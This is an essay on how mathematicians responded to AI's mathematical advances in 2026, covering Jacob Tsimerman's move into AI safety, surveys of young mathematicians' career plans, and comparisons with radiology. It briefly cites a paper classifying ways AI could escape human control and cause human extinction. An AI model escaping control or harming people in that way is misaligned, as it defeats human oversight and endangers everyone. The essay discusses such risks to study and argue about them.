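The best-known mathematician to choose AI safety is Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto. On 23 July 2026, he received a Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia. At a press conference that day, he announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. The next day, he told Understanding AI that he wanted to use the publicity: "I'm trying to direct people into AI safety as much as I can."

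Tsimerman is unusually frank about wanting to win. He told Quanta Magazine, in *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), that mathematicians talk about truth and beauty when they stand back, but "when you're zoomed in, you just want to win". As a teenager he practised Olympiad problems five hours a day. He retired from competitions after a perfect score in 2004, because further contests could only spoil his record. Two years before the medal he let himself become obsessed with it, and gave up enjoyable side projects for work he thought would count with the judges.

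By the time he won, he expected AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. He had stopped taking graduate students, for fear of preparing them for a career that might not exist. In May he had explained online that his own work was exposed because he spent nearly all his time solving problems. If somebody settled the general form of one of them, the Zilber–Pink conjecture, his main research area would disappear. The Chinese outlet 量子位, in *新晋菲尔兹奖得主，当天宣布加入OpenAI* (2026), quotes him as adding that everyone in the area would have to look for new problems, which is disorienting and takes a lot of energy.

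Tsimerman feared AI before it was about to spoil the contest he enjoyed. In July 2025, when the best models had only just reached the level of top school students in mathematics contests, he published a paper with Andrew Critch, a friend from maths camp who works on AI risk. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the ways in which AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans, and gives examples. In some of them people use or misuse AI, and in others AI escapes human control and acts on its own. The paper presents these as possibilities that people can work to avoid. The automation of mathematics and the medal may both explain why Tsimerman moved in the summer of 2026, but neither explains why he chose safety when Ono chose a company that builds AI for mathematics.

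Tsimerman's stated reasons are that AI safety is the most important issue of our time and that the best place to work on it is inside a machine learning lab, as Nichols (2026) reported in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*. He told Quanta Magazine that mathematicians could help to understand how systems of AI agents behave, and could prove that such systems won't act in unintended ways. He wants a very high level of assurance because the stakes are so high.

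In early August Tsimerman helped to run a one-day meeting at OpenAI's San Francisco offices, where about 40 mathematicians discussed the future of mathematical education and research once AI is "robustly superhuman". Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who also helped to organise it, told The Washington Post that mathematicians might collaborate by the hundred, as software engineers do, select from AI's discoveries like museum curators, or switch to AI safety. The organisers had been planning the meeting for months, so it wasn't a response to Tsimerman's announcement.

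A month later Tsimerman launched his own organisation, the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI). Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* that he will be its scientific director and that he took leave from Toronto to work at OpenAI. It isn't clear whether he has kept the OpenAI job. MAISI plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from and work with the people who build the most advanced models. The funder Coefficient Giving provided an initial $10 million. According to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, MAISI is independent of any company or university and will start its first full research semester in January 2027. Tsimerman has also kept making the case in public. On 30 November, in *We Don’t Know How AI Systems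 Work. Mathematics Can Help*, Tsimerman (2026) argued for mathematics as a precise and rigorous way to understand a technology's foundations.

### How one move could recruit others

Tsimerman's move gives other mathematicians some information about the risk. They may reason that if someone this able gives up research at his peak, the danger deserves a closer look. Leaving is more convincing than signing a letter because it means giving up more. But Tsimerman gave up less than he would have a year earlier. At 38 he had won the medal in the last round for which he was eligible, and he has a professorship to return to. He is also better qualified to judge whether AI will overtake mathematicians than whether it will kill everyone. Anyone who had read the 2025 paper already knew that he took extinction seriously, and learned from his move only how strongly he felt.

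The move may also make leaving easier for people who are already worried but stay because leaving looks like failure. Nobody can plausibly say that a new Fields Medallist left because he wasn't good enough. This probably helps tenured professors most, because they can spend a semester at MAISI and return to their posts, whereas a doctoral student who leaves a programme may not get back in.

Colleagues can also disapprove of a move into AI safety. *As mathematicians grapple with AI, divisions are multiplying* (Allison, 2026) quotes a mathematics professor who, speaking off the record, called the announcement a "dick move". BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* quotes a post by Luca Ambrogioni, a machine learning professor, who joked that it was like hiring the footballer Lionel Messi as a project manager. The joke implies that safety work would waste Tsimerman's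 talent. That opinion would have to change before AI safety could compete with mathematics for prestige.

A famous entrant will find it harder to give the field lasting status. Tsimerman earned his medal for helping to prove the André–Oort conjecture, a central problem about the links between arithmetic and geometry. For AI safety to gain standing of its own, mathematicians would have to admire work done in it. MAISI will publish some ideas quickly in lecture notes and blogs, without waiting for peer review, and Tsimerman told Be Giant, "We really aren't interested in credit at all." That makes sense for someone who thinks he is in a race, but a Fields Medallist can do without credit much more easily than a postdoctoral researcher who will be looking for a job in a year. If hiring committees counted lecture notes on AI safety, which the Harvard recommendations on incentives might lead them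 to do, MAISI's approach would do less harm to younger people's careers.

Personal networks can recruit people even where prestige has no effect. Critch was a friend before he was a co-author, and 40 mathematicians who spend a day at OpenAI's offices leave knowing whom to ask about a job. Data on who visits MAISI could help to separate these influences. If most visitors are number theorists who already knew Tsimerman, networks would be the most likely explanation. If they are strangers from distant fields who say they have changed their minds about the danger, that would suggest new information brought them. If they were worried long before July but had never acted, the medal probably made them feel that acting was acceptable.

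There is very little evidence of imitators so far. Nobody seems to have published a count of mathematicians who followed Tsimerman into AI safety, and the parallel cases don't show his influence. Ono moved earlier, and to a different kind of work. The Fields Institute in Toronto was already recruiting people with doctorates in mathematics and other subjects for fellowships with access to AI safety mentors. Selection was due to start in February 2026, five months before the medal, according to the advertisement for its *Centre for Mathematical AI*. Researchers from cryptography and other fields founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), which seeks precise definitions of safety and designs that provably meet them. It resembles MAISI, but nothing suggests that its founders were copying Tsimerman.

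Even if the Understanding AI article interested a reader in AI safety, it would be hard to tell whether he was the cause. The article quoted his wish to direct people into the field, but it also carried an advertisement for 80,000 Hours, the careers-advice nonprofit, and one reader commented that they had looked at the sponsor.

MAISI would bring in thirty people for one semester a year, adding about 15 FTEs, or 2.5% of the roughly 600 technical staff in McAleese's count for 2025. Its effect on recruitment will depend mainly on how many participants stay in the field or bring in their students.

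### Reasons to stay in mathematics

Yu Deng of the University of Chicago, who won a Fields Medal on the same day as Tsimerman, disagreed with him at the same press conference. Deng expects mathematicians to develop new theories and frameworks while AI fills in technical details. He also expects them to count more of the work as technical detail as AI gets stronger, and the joy of studying mathematics to remain. Many of the more than 20 mathematicians whom Understanding AI interviewed held similar views. Calculators and computer algebra had already taken over work that once counted as research, and mathematicians had moved on to new problems.

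Tsimerman replied that people had first said AI would never do mathematics, and then that it could do contest problems but never research. Deng's argument depends on people staying ahead in at least one important part of mathematics. That has become harder to rely on since AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, though inventing a theory is a different task from solving a problem someone else has posed.

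Daniel Litt, a colleague of Tsimerman's at Toronto, imagines a library that holds a proof of every theorem, with excellent guides who can find and explain any of them. He thinks mathematicians would be thrilled and would immediately start asking questions and working until they understood the answers. This is a good reason for a curious person to keep doing mathematics even if AI is better at everything, but it doesn't explain who would pay for it, and nobody in the library could be the first to prove a theorem. Litt knows that the profession is more fragile than mathematics itself. At the August meeting he gave a talk called "The End of Mathematics", about a worst case in which AI produces so much research that there is little incentive to keep human experts. He considers that outcome unlikely.

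In a May post responding to Litt, Tsimerman mainly argued that many people enjoy mathematics chiefly because they like solving problems, and may not want to continue if that disappears. Both can be right about different people. If so, mathematicians who care most about being first are the most likely to leave, and those who mainly want to understand things are more likely to stay.

Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, gave a public lecture the day after the press conference. According to Howlett, he spoke of "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". Tao listed several reasons for doing research and argued that until recently mathematicians didn't have to choose among them, because solving a hard problem usually also improved human understanding and helped build a community working on related questions. AI can now solve the problem without doing either. Tao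 thought mathematicians were very close to having a major proved and verified result that no human could understand or explain. He wants them to state which goals they care about, which would also mean deciding what to admire.

On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medallists published a declaration and invited others to sign. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains the full text. The signatories argue that solving problems is only a proxy for conceptual understanding, and that AI companies damage mathematics when they treat famous problems as benchmarks. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which the community then spent years simplifying and teaching. Companies now hastily announce solutions without a proper write-up or citations of earlier work. The signatories fear that mass-producing true-or-false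 answers could "destroy fertile ground", and that AI's ideas will never become fully alive unless mathematicians are willing to develop them.

Deng and Tao signed the declaration, but Tsimerman isn't among the first 25 signatories. The medallists use the vocabulary of AI safety, but the misalignment in their title is between the goals of companies and those of mathematicians. They ask mathematicians, companies and society to address it urgently, and don't suggest that anyone change fields. Their declaration probably does as much to raise the prestige of staying in mathematics as Tsimerman's move does to raise that of leaving. Funding is comparable too: in October the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians adapt to AI, 1.5 times the size of MAISI's first grant.

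### Objections to joining the companies

Some mathematicians object more to OpenAI than to AI safety. Joshua Grochow, a computer scientist and mathematician at the University of Colorado Boulder, told Allison that AI companies use mathematics for publicity, claiming that because they have solved the intellectually hardest thing there is, they can solve everything. A company that employs a Fields Medallist gains some of his prestige whatever he works on, and perhaps even if his safety research fails. Gamburd likens the mathematical literature to common land that the companies are enclosing, and expects mathematicians to start hiding their work again. The Washington Post reported that others want mathematicians to avoid AI and AI companies altogether.

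The argument for joining a lab like OpenAI is that the people who build the most capable systems are the ones who can make them safer, and outsiders may not get to examine those systems. Evidence that Tsimerman had changed something at OpenAI would strengthen this argument, but he has been there only a few months. Recruits may also drift into capability work, whatever their initial motives.

Mathematicians can also advise the companies without joining them. When OpenAI approached some mathematicians about an external advisory board, they decided, with OpenAI's agreement, to set up an independent group instead. The nine unpaid members of the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) will advise any company whose AI could greatly change mathematics. Their first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release a large number of new mathematical results. Hairer (2026) writes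 in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the members have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements. Hairer had signed the medallists' declaration earlier that month, so he was criticising the companies while advising them.

The group can't make a company follow its advice, and it focuses on the health of mathematics rather than catastrophic risk. A similar group for safety work would suit people who can review a plan or a result from outside much better than people who need daily access to an unreleased model. MAISI is a middle option because it offers contact with the companies' researchers without requiring anyone to work for a company. That should make it acceptable to at least some of the mathematicians who were angry in July.

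### Entrants who want status

When AI safety was obscure, a successful mathematician who joined the field gave up status, so those who joined probably cared about the problem. If the field becomes prestigious, it will also attract some people who mainly want prestige.

Suppose that 90% of 600 technical researchers joined AI safety for the mission, and that 200 more people then join, only half of them for the mission. The share of mission-driven people falls from 90% to 80%, but their number rises from 540 to 640. The field is no worse off unless the other 100 newcomers do harm or use up scarce resources. They may well use up scarce resources, since mentors are in short supply and a fellowship place given to one person is unavailable to another.

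One can reply that the motive doesn't matter as long as the work gets done. Tsimerman's career supports this. He had long wanted to finish a paper with Arul Shankar but kept avoiding its dense technical details. Hoping to win the Fields Medal, he spent several months working through the calculations with Shankar, and they posted the result in August 2025. Wanting the prize got him to finish the paper when enjoyment alone hadn't. Other mathematicians can check the proof without knowing why it was written.

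The reply works less well where research is hard to check. Carlsmith thinks people can often judge conceptual safety research only by thinking about it. In this area, an ambitious newcomer can impress other mathematicians by proving a difficult theorem about an idealised agent without making any real system safer. A good definition of what "safe" means for such a system might be more useful. RESI's founders consider such definitions central to their work, but under the rules Bessis describes, mathematicians get no credit for them. A mathematician who cares deeply about the mission may also have learned to value theorems over definitions, so choosing people for their motives wouldn't solve the problem. Giving credit for definitions would help more.

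Motives still matter for actions that earn no credit. A safety researcher may need to withhold a result that would speed up capability work, report that a favourite method failed, or tell an employer that a model isn't ready. Each can lower the researcher's standing, and often nobody would notice if the researcher didn't do it. Someone who mainly wants status could be valuable on a team whose experiments others can rerun. Letting that person set the agenda or decide which results to publish would be riskier, and a senior mathematician with a famous prize is likely to be offered such a role early on.

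## Early-career mathematicians: what they say they will do

Most of the mathematicians who argued about AI in public in 2026 had permanent jobs. In September, three doctoral students at MIT began surveying those who didn't. They first gave a questionnaire to the graduate students in their own mathematics department and discussed the results in an open letter to the department. Then they wrote a broader version for graduate students and postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after the doctorate) at any university. They published the answers to the second questionnaire at the end of October in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026).

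### The autumn survey

The form opened on 17 September, nine days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, and closed on 8 October. Colleagues elsewhere were asked to send it to their departments' mailing lists, and it also spread by word of mouth and in conference group chats. It received 268 responses from nearly 60 institutions, about 85% from graduate students and 15% from postdocs. Most respondents were pure mathematicians working in the United States.

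Of the 266 people who answered the main career question, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the last couple of months. Most of the other results appear only in charts. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) and *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (Radar Digital, 2026) both give percentages from the charts, and their figures agree wherever they overlap. A tenure-track job (second row below) is one that can lead to a permanent professorship.

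| Question | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | Lower: 69.9% | Higher: 9% |
| Effect of AI on getting a tenure-track job | Harder: 76.3% | Easier: 6.9% |
| Effect of AI on motivation for research | Less: 77% | More: 10% |
| Using AI for research | Dislike it: 55% | Like it: 31% |

Although 186 people said that their chance of staying had fallen, far fewer had decided to leave. According to Radar Digital, 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8% had decided to. It isn't clear whether the 8% is a share of everyone surveyed, which would be about 21 people, or of those who had considered a change, which would be about 17. The question about staying recorded only the direction of the change, so a student who went from 95% sure of staying to 90% counts the same as one who went from 80% to 10%.

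The paper acknowledges that its survey isn't rigorous and that the authors' opinions may have affected both the questions and the choice of departments. People who were upset about AI also had more reason to respond. If those who felt less sure of staying were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share would be 54%, and if they were three times as likely, it would be 44%. It would therefore take a lot of bias to overturn the conclusion that many young mathematicians feel less sure of staying, but the exact figure is not very reliable.

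The responses are also out of date. Almost all came in before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 further solutions to open problems, and before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. Those events may have made people gloomier. But the form opened during the uproar over Navier–Stokes, and one respondent thought many mathematicians were grieving and would feel better in time.

The main career question didn't mention AI, although the questions before and after it did, and young American researchers had other reasons to lose confidence. *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (Powell, 2026) reports that fewer of these researchers plan academic careers and more doubt the value of a PhD, amid changes in policy on funding and international students. But the federal cuts began in early 2025, and the mathematicians were describing a change over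 a couple of months in the summer and autumn of 2026. AI is probably the main reason for that change, even if funding had already made many of them pessimistic.

### Reasons for leaving

About half of the free responses, chosen at random, were published. Many of these respondents are afraid that someone else will publish their results first. One described a lab that had agreed to work on a problem with little use of AI. After the lab presented the work to a visiting graduate student, the visitor privately sent the head of the lab an AI-generated proof. Another respondent was deterred from at least two projects by the risk of spending two months on a known conjecture, only for a model to solve it in one attempt. Others no longer mention open problems or future directions in their papers.

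*Mathematicians need to act*, by the early-career mathematician tasmin (2026), explains why the theft of unfinished ideas is a new danger. Mathematicians could safely discuss such ideas partly because stealing one took so much effort. Carrying out tasmin's promising strategy for proving a result would take another person three to six months, and the write-up would run to about 70 pages. Colleagues would also think it bad taste to take the idea from a junior researcher. A frontier model could perhaps do the same work for about $200.

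AI has also taken over many of the problems that supervisors used to give beginners, such as extending a known proof to a slightly more general case. One respondent's first paper came from simple but tedious calculations that an older graduate student needed. AI could now do them easily, but the respondent learned a great deal and gained a mentor for the rest of the doctorate. This respondent wants supervisors to keep giving students such projects even if ChatGPT could do them, which would preserve the training but might leave the student with nothing publishable. tasmin mentions a more hopeful idea from Timothy Gowers, another well-known mathematician. If the new standard is to prove something with AI that AI can't prove alone, students may find it easier to meet than the old one, though it will get harder as the models improve.

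Respondents don't know how hiring committees will judge work done with AI. One feared that committees would come to expect people to have dozens of papers they don't fully understand. Another foresaw a "class struggle" between those who can afford the most powerful models and those who can't. Of the 181 respondents who said how they paid for an AI subscription, 62% used their own money. About 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive ChatGPT plan, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026). Many would apparently rather not use the AI they pay for. One doctoral student avoids AI to learn, but sees students who use it publish more.

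Etingof and Gerovitch's proposal to judge candidates by talks and oral examinations would help such students, but only once departments adopt it. DeepTech reports that more than half of respondents rated their own department's response to AI poorly.

One respondent imagined an administrator choosing between $2,000 worth of AI use for a professor and a postdoc who costs $40,000 a year, and had no faith that the administrator would choose the postdoc. Nearly 70% of respondents worried that money for basic mathematics was flowing to private AI labs. After the survey closed, the Simons Foundation announced a $15 million effort, but a reader of Terence Tao's blog, quoted by DeepTech, pointed out that the whole sum would pay for only a few dozen two-year postdocs, and that most of it was going to learning tools and to checking AI's results.

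Others expect to enjoy the work less. One would rather leave than do the "maximum AI" version of mathematics. Another spent two weeks on a technical proof that turned out to be wrong, watched AI immediately find a much shorter one, and decided never to do that kind of work by hand again. A third, whom several professors had asked to check AI-generated proofs, felt demoted from collaborator to "machine checker".

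Established mathematicians often suggest that people could concentrate on "proof digestion", which the survey defines as everything between the formal validation of a proof and the community's deep understanding of it, including giving talks and writing survey papers. According to DeepTech, more than half of respondents wouldn't want a career in mathematics if proof digestion became the main creative task. Yet among respondents' favourite aspects of mathematics, understanding a field deeply and creating or appreciating beauty both ranked above solving problems.

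These answers complicate the prediction that mathematicians who love competition will leave and those who love understanding will stay. Many people who want to understand mathematics apparently want to do it by finding proofs themselves. One respondent compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. Every plank is solid, but someone who has never touched the rock in the valley doesn't know why the bridge had to go there. Some also doubted that jobs digesting proofs would exist. One thought tenured people were leading the discussion of proof digestion, and found it hard to imagine anyone funding such work on a large scale.

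### Respondents who are more productive or unmoved

Some respondents are doing better because of AI. One reported much faster research and much stronger results. Another gets stuck much less often, but has missed obvious observations because the model didn't suggest them. A third can work on several projects at once and spends more time on the big picture, but expects AI to overtake people at that too within a year or so, and is "much more pessimistic about the future". So people can be more productive and still be less inclined to stay.

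The mathematicians who are unmoved give various reasons. One never cared much about personally pushing the frontier forward: "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine." Another thinks it inconsistent to call mathematics beautiful and then quit because AI is better at it. An applied mathematician is comfortable betting that AI won't replace people who understand several disciplines and can combine them. One respondent considers AI deeply incompetent at original research, which is very hard to defend given the results of 2026. Another finds it equally plausible that demand for mathematicians will rise, because it will take more of them to keep up with what AI produces.

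### Ken Ono's talk and the difference tenure makes

On 10 September, two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Ken Ono spoke to about 150 students, postdocs and professors at the University of California, Berkeley. He warned them that they might be graduating into a profession that didn't exist, and told them, "You need to brace." Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) recounts that the audience reacted with anger and frustration, and that every slide drew more questions. One attendee wasn't sure what the takeaway was supposed to be.

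Ono had been more specific with Po-Ling Loh, a statistician at Cambridge, who described their conversation in a column for the Institute of Mathematical Statistics. He thought the best way to train current doctoral students in mathematics was to encourage them to explore other fields and show them careers outside universities. He predicted that within three to five years, theoretical research would shrink to a small fraction of its current size, and the remaining academics would work more like scholars in the humanities. He also assured Loh that AI couldn't "solve" some applied sciences, where people would continue to lead research.

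That may be good advice, despite the anger in the room. But Ono, like Tsimerman, moved while on leave from a professorship, and most of the people he was warning had nothing comparable to fall back on.

Tenure also affects the risk AI poses to a mathematician's career. When AI takes over theorem proving, a tenured professor may lose prestige but will usually keep the salary. Someone five years from a permanent job, even if otherwise certain to get it, runs the same risk of being overtaken by AI as a student starting a five-year doctorate. One respondent pointed out that senior researchers proved their expertise before AI could do the work, and asked how a future committee would recognise ability in someone whose papers AI can replicate.

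Loh was alarmed when GPT-5.5 turned out to be so good at mathematics, then reassured because she would still get a fair amount of satisfaction from teaching if research disappeared from her job. She stopped feeling reassured when she thought about her students and postdocs, because she couldn't envision a future for them in academic research. She proposes journals that accept only papers on which enough experts in an area have collaborated, so that nobody gains by being first. Newcomers would attract collaborators by posting their ideas in public. This would reduce the fear of being scooped if everyone took part, but until then newcomers would be taking a risk that many survey respondents now avoid.

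Younger mathematicians may be more likely than professors to leave mathematics. A second-year student, for example, has no professorship to lose and has decades in which to benefit from retraining.

Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon told Understanding AI in July that early-career mathematicians were generally more anxious because they were less established. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, the mathematician Baker (2026) found the anxiety of students and untenured faculty understandable but thought it didn't entirely match reality, partly because mathematicians have never agreed on their value to society. Comparing early-career and established mathematicians directly would require answers from both groups, and the MIT students surveyed only one. On 24 October, *Informal questionnaire for researchers* (Hagen, 2026) invited mathematicians of every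 rank to publicly answer questions about their views, professional position and economic circumstances. Like the MIT survey, it isn't meant to be rigorous, but it could show whether people with permanent jobs give different reasons.

### Applications and departures

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many people applied for doctorates in mathematics in 2026, or of how many students and postdocs left the subject. The 15% fall in doctoral admissions that Roytburg reported is in the number of people admitted, which depends on funding as well as demand. Chu reported in MIT's student newspaper that universities including MIT have shrunk many graduate programmes since the federal cuts began. One mechanical engineering student at MIT decided not to apply for master's and doctoral programmes starting in autumn 2026, and gave the cuts as a primary reason. Admissions figures would not distinguish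 a mathematics student who didn't apply because of the cuts from one who didn't apply because of AI.

*What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?*, an article from Washington University in St Louis, suggests that graduate enrolment may take five to seven years to drop as students reconsider their prospects. That is plausible for enrolment, because a department with several applicants for each place can lose many of them and still fill its programme. Applications should fall much sooner. Most American doctoral programmes take applications in December and January, so students applying for autumn 2027 are the first to apply knowing about Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. If departments publish how many applied, the effect could be visible in 2027.

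The only evidence of departures is individual accounts. In September 2026 an academic mathematician wrote in the forum post *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* that senior researchers, some of whom had run leading research groups for decades, were leaving for frontier AI labs and that many more would soon follow. The post describes the writer's acquaintances, who may not be typical, and gives no total. They are also mostly established researchers, whereas the survey was about students and postdocs.

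### How many are thinking of AI safety

None of the survey's career questions covered where people would go if they left. In one published response, a respondent says AI safety is the main career change they are considering, provided they become worried enough about existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or something comparable) and believe they could make a difference. Another wonders about studying something more applied. A third plans to carry on with mathematics but be ready to change careers if forced to.

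Only a random half of the free responses were published, but that is enough to estimate roughly how many similar answers are in the other half. If eight people had named AI safety as a destination, there would be only about a 4% chance of seeing at most one of them in the published half, so probably fewer than eight of the 268 mentioned it. More may have been considering it, since the form only invited "any more thoughts" on careers, and respondents could refuse to be quoted.

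Several other respondents considered the danger from AI far more important than the future of mathematics. One said they felt like a dinosaur worrying that the incoming meteor's shadow would spoil a trip to the beach. Another called concerns about mathematics "parochial" and thought they could wait until it was clear whether humanity would survive. None of them mentioned planning to work on AI safety. For the one person who is considering it, the deciding factor is the danger rather than the job market.

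Established mathematicians are worried too. Luckhurst (2026) reports in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* that 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society wrote to its president in September, asking for an AI "emergency" to be declared, and that another 500 mathematicians later endorsed the letter. The signatories were extremely concerned about what the pace of AI development meant for humanity and for their own subject. Together with the endorsers, they are nearly as numerous as the 600 or so technical safety researchers in McAleese's count, but signing a letter doesn't commit anyone to changing jobs. The society responded with a conference on 29 October, which about 300 people attended in London and 700 online.

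Someone who loses faith in an academic career may well hear from an AI company before hearing the case for AI safety. The forum poster complained that top mathematicians were going to OpenAI without having considered existential risk "for five minutes". In conversation, the poster had persuaded about 20 people that the probability of catastrophe was above 5%. The poster mainly wanted to persuade mathematicians not to join the labs, and thought this would be much easier than recruiting them to alignment, which was a stretch goal. A reader worried that as AI safety grew, newcomers would have worse strategic judgement on average than the people who had seen the problem early. Someone replied that the average might not matter if people with technical skill deferred to a few with good judgement.

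tasmin did predict in August that young mathematicians would end up in AI safety, but as a warning. Talented people would leave because they felt that they no longer added value, and AI companies would lure them into safety departments "to solve the problems that they are actively creating". tasmin wants mathematicians to stop collaborating with AI companies for the foreseeable future. Readers who agree would presumably turn down a safety job at OpenAI, however worried they were, and would need a place at a nonprofit or a university.

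### Ways from mathematics into alignment

*Math for AI safety* (2026), subtitled an invitation for mathematicians, lists several places to start. The Iliad Intensive is a one-month, full-time course on the theory of alignment for mathematicians, physicists and theoretical computer scientists. The ARENA curriculum teaches the engineering. SPAR and MATS match newcomers with a mentor for a first research project, and many research institutes take fellows or visitors for longer stays.

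Few of these programmes have published how many mathematicians they take. MAISI's 30 or so places are for faculty members, who already have the most freedom to experiment. A doctoral student would probably do better to start with the Iliad Intensive. At a hazard rate of 0.35, a month of training reduces a career's value by about 3%, and a student may be able to fit it in without leaving the doctorate.

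The invitation also comes with problems to work on. While the paper was in preparation, Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems in eight research agendas, now in a public repository. Mario Brčić maintains a separate collection of computer-checked proofs relevant to AI safety and verdicts on proposed solutions to the repository's problems. Gamburd quotes a mathematician who thinks his colleagues have unusual leverage over AI safety, because universities supply much of the labs' staff and many of the unsolved problems are mathematical. The same mathematician says his colleagues cope with heavy news by concentrating on "enticing little puzzles". A list of AI safety puzzles could turn that habit toward safety research.

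It could also lead them to work on the wrong problems. One commenter on the forum post recalled that around 2012 to 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation, presented alignment as more of a mathematical problem than a programming one, and tried to divide it into pieces that mathematicians would enjoy. The institute later mostly gave up on finishing its technical programme in time. The commenter asked whether this approach had ever interested anyone whom the general arguments had not, and no one in the discussion offered a clear example. Another participant thought many of the open problems were too hard or too vague, and that someone would have to make them tractable while keeping them relevant to AI.

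Once a problem is precise enough for a computer to check the answer, AI can try to solve it too. A student who left number theory for fear of being scooped by AI could therefore be scooped by the same models in alignment. This would hurt the student's publication record just as much, but anyone who wanted the problem solved because AI is dangerous would have reason to be pleased.

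## How other professions responded when expert work was threatened

Useful figures on applications to study mathematics won't be available before 2027, but experts in some other professions faced a comparable threat years ago, and there are figures on how they responded. Medical students have had ten years to react to a forecast that AI would replace radiologists. American mathematicians faced a sudden influx of very strong competitors when the Soviet Union collapsed. Computing students are reacting to the same AI as the young mathematicians, and they too have told interviewers which areas they hope will be safe.

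### Radiology after 2016

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. In the United States, new doctors apply for training posts called residencies, which last several years, and a national programme matches applicants to posts each March. Medical students who believed Hinton could apply for another specialty.

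Some medical students have said that AI put them off radiology. *Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty* (the São Paulo survey) covers 101 medical students, of whom 26 had at some point considered radiology. Eighteen of the 26 had dropped the idea, 11 of them because of AI. Those 11 are 42% of the students who had considered the specialty, but the sample is small, and a questionnaire about AI may prompt respondents to give AI as their reason. Nearly two-thirds of all the students surveyed said they didn't know much about the technology.

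The 281 students in *Impact of the Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* were calmer. About 10% said they would change their choice of specialty because of AI, 34% said they might, and 57% said they would not. Those who wanted to go into radiology were more hesitant than the others. Surveys like these include few students who seriously intend to enter the specialty. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Bin Dahmash, Alabdulkareem and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 476 Saudi students in April 2019, and only 34 named radiology as their first choice.

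Application figures are better evidence of what students did. The APDR, an association of American radiology programme directors, has published the number of diagnostic radiology posts and the ratio of posts to applicants. Dividing the number of posts by this ratio gives the approximate number of applicants.

| Year of match | Posts | Applicants (approximate) | Applicants per post |
|---|---|---|---|
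| 2018 | 1,099 | 2,000 | 1.8 |
| 2019 | 1,117 | 1,830 | 1.6 |
| 2020 | 1,146 | 1,790 | 1.6 |
| 2021 | 1,139 | 1,900 | 1.7 |
| 2022 | 1,155 | 2,180 | 1.9 |
| 2023 | 1,176 | 2,350 | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 1,186 | 2,280 | 1.9 |
| 2025 | 1,230 | 2,160 | 1.8 |

The number of radiology applicants fell by about 10% between 2018 and 2020, then rose by about 31% to a peak in 2023. The first three years alone might have suggested that Hinton was deterring students. Training programmes expanded despite his advice, offering 12% more posts in 2025 than in 2018, and filled nearly all of them. Radiology Business puts the share filled at between 96.9% and 100% in every year from 2019 to 2024, and AuntMinnie's *Diagnostic radiology positions fall short of 100 filled* (2025) gives 97.4% for 2025.

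So the fear doesn't seem to have caused lasting avoidance, at least until 2023. But the series begins more than a year after Hinton's remark, so it would miss an immediate fall, and it can't show how many people would have applied if he had said nothing. The share of posts filled is also an insensitive measure, because with 1.8 applicants per post, the number of applicants could fall by about 45% before programmes had too few.

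Since 2023 the number of applicants has been falling again. Francis Deng, a radiologist and former board member of the matching programme, uses a narrower count and put the 2026 figure at 1,741, 14% below the 2023 peak of 2,014 (RT Medical, 2026). The number fell by only about 1% in 2026, but the total for all specialties rose by 875 to 53,373 (AMA, *Largest Match Day on record*, 2026). One possible explanation is a second wave of fear about AI, since students in the 2023 match had applied in autumn 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Another is that, with two applicants for every post, some students may have looked for a specialty where they had better odds.

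Programmes meanwhile offered about 3% more posts in 2026, which RT Medical attributes to an ageing population and more scans per patient. Hinton forecast how well AI would read scans, but hospitals' need for radiologists also depends on how many scans doctors order and how much of a radiologist's work is reading them.

Medical students who ignored Hinton's 2016 prediction have done well so far. That is weak evidence against the forecasts of 2026, because Hinton was predicting an ability that AI didn't yet have, while mathematicians are reacting to theorems that AI has already proved.

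### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

For most of the twentieth century, Soviet mathematicians worked largely apart from Western ones. The authorities read their letters and required them to get special permission to publish abroad. The two communities came to specialise in different fields. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and 336 of them settled in the United States.

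In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), the economists Borjas and Doran used this history as a natural experiment. They compared American mathematicians who had worked in the Soviets' favoured fields with those who hadn't, both before and after 1992. Hardly anyone had foreseen the collapse, so the Americans couldn't have chosen their fields to avoid the newcomers or to work with them.

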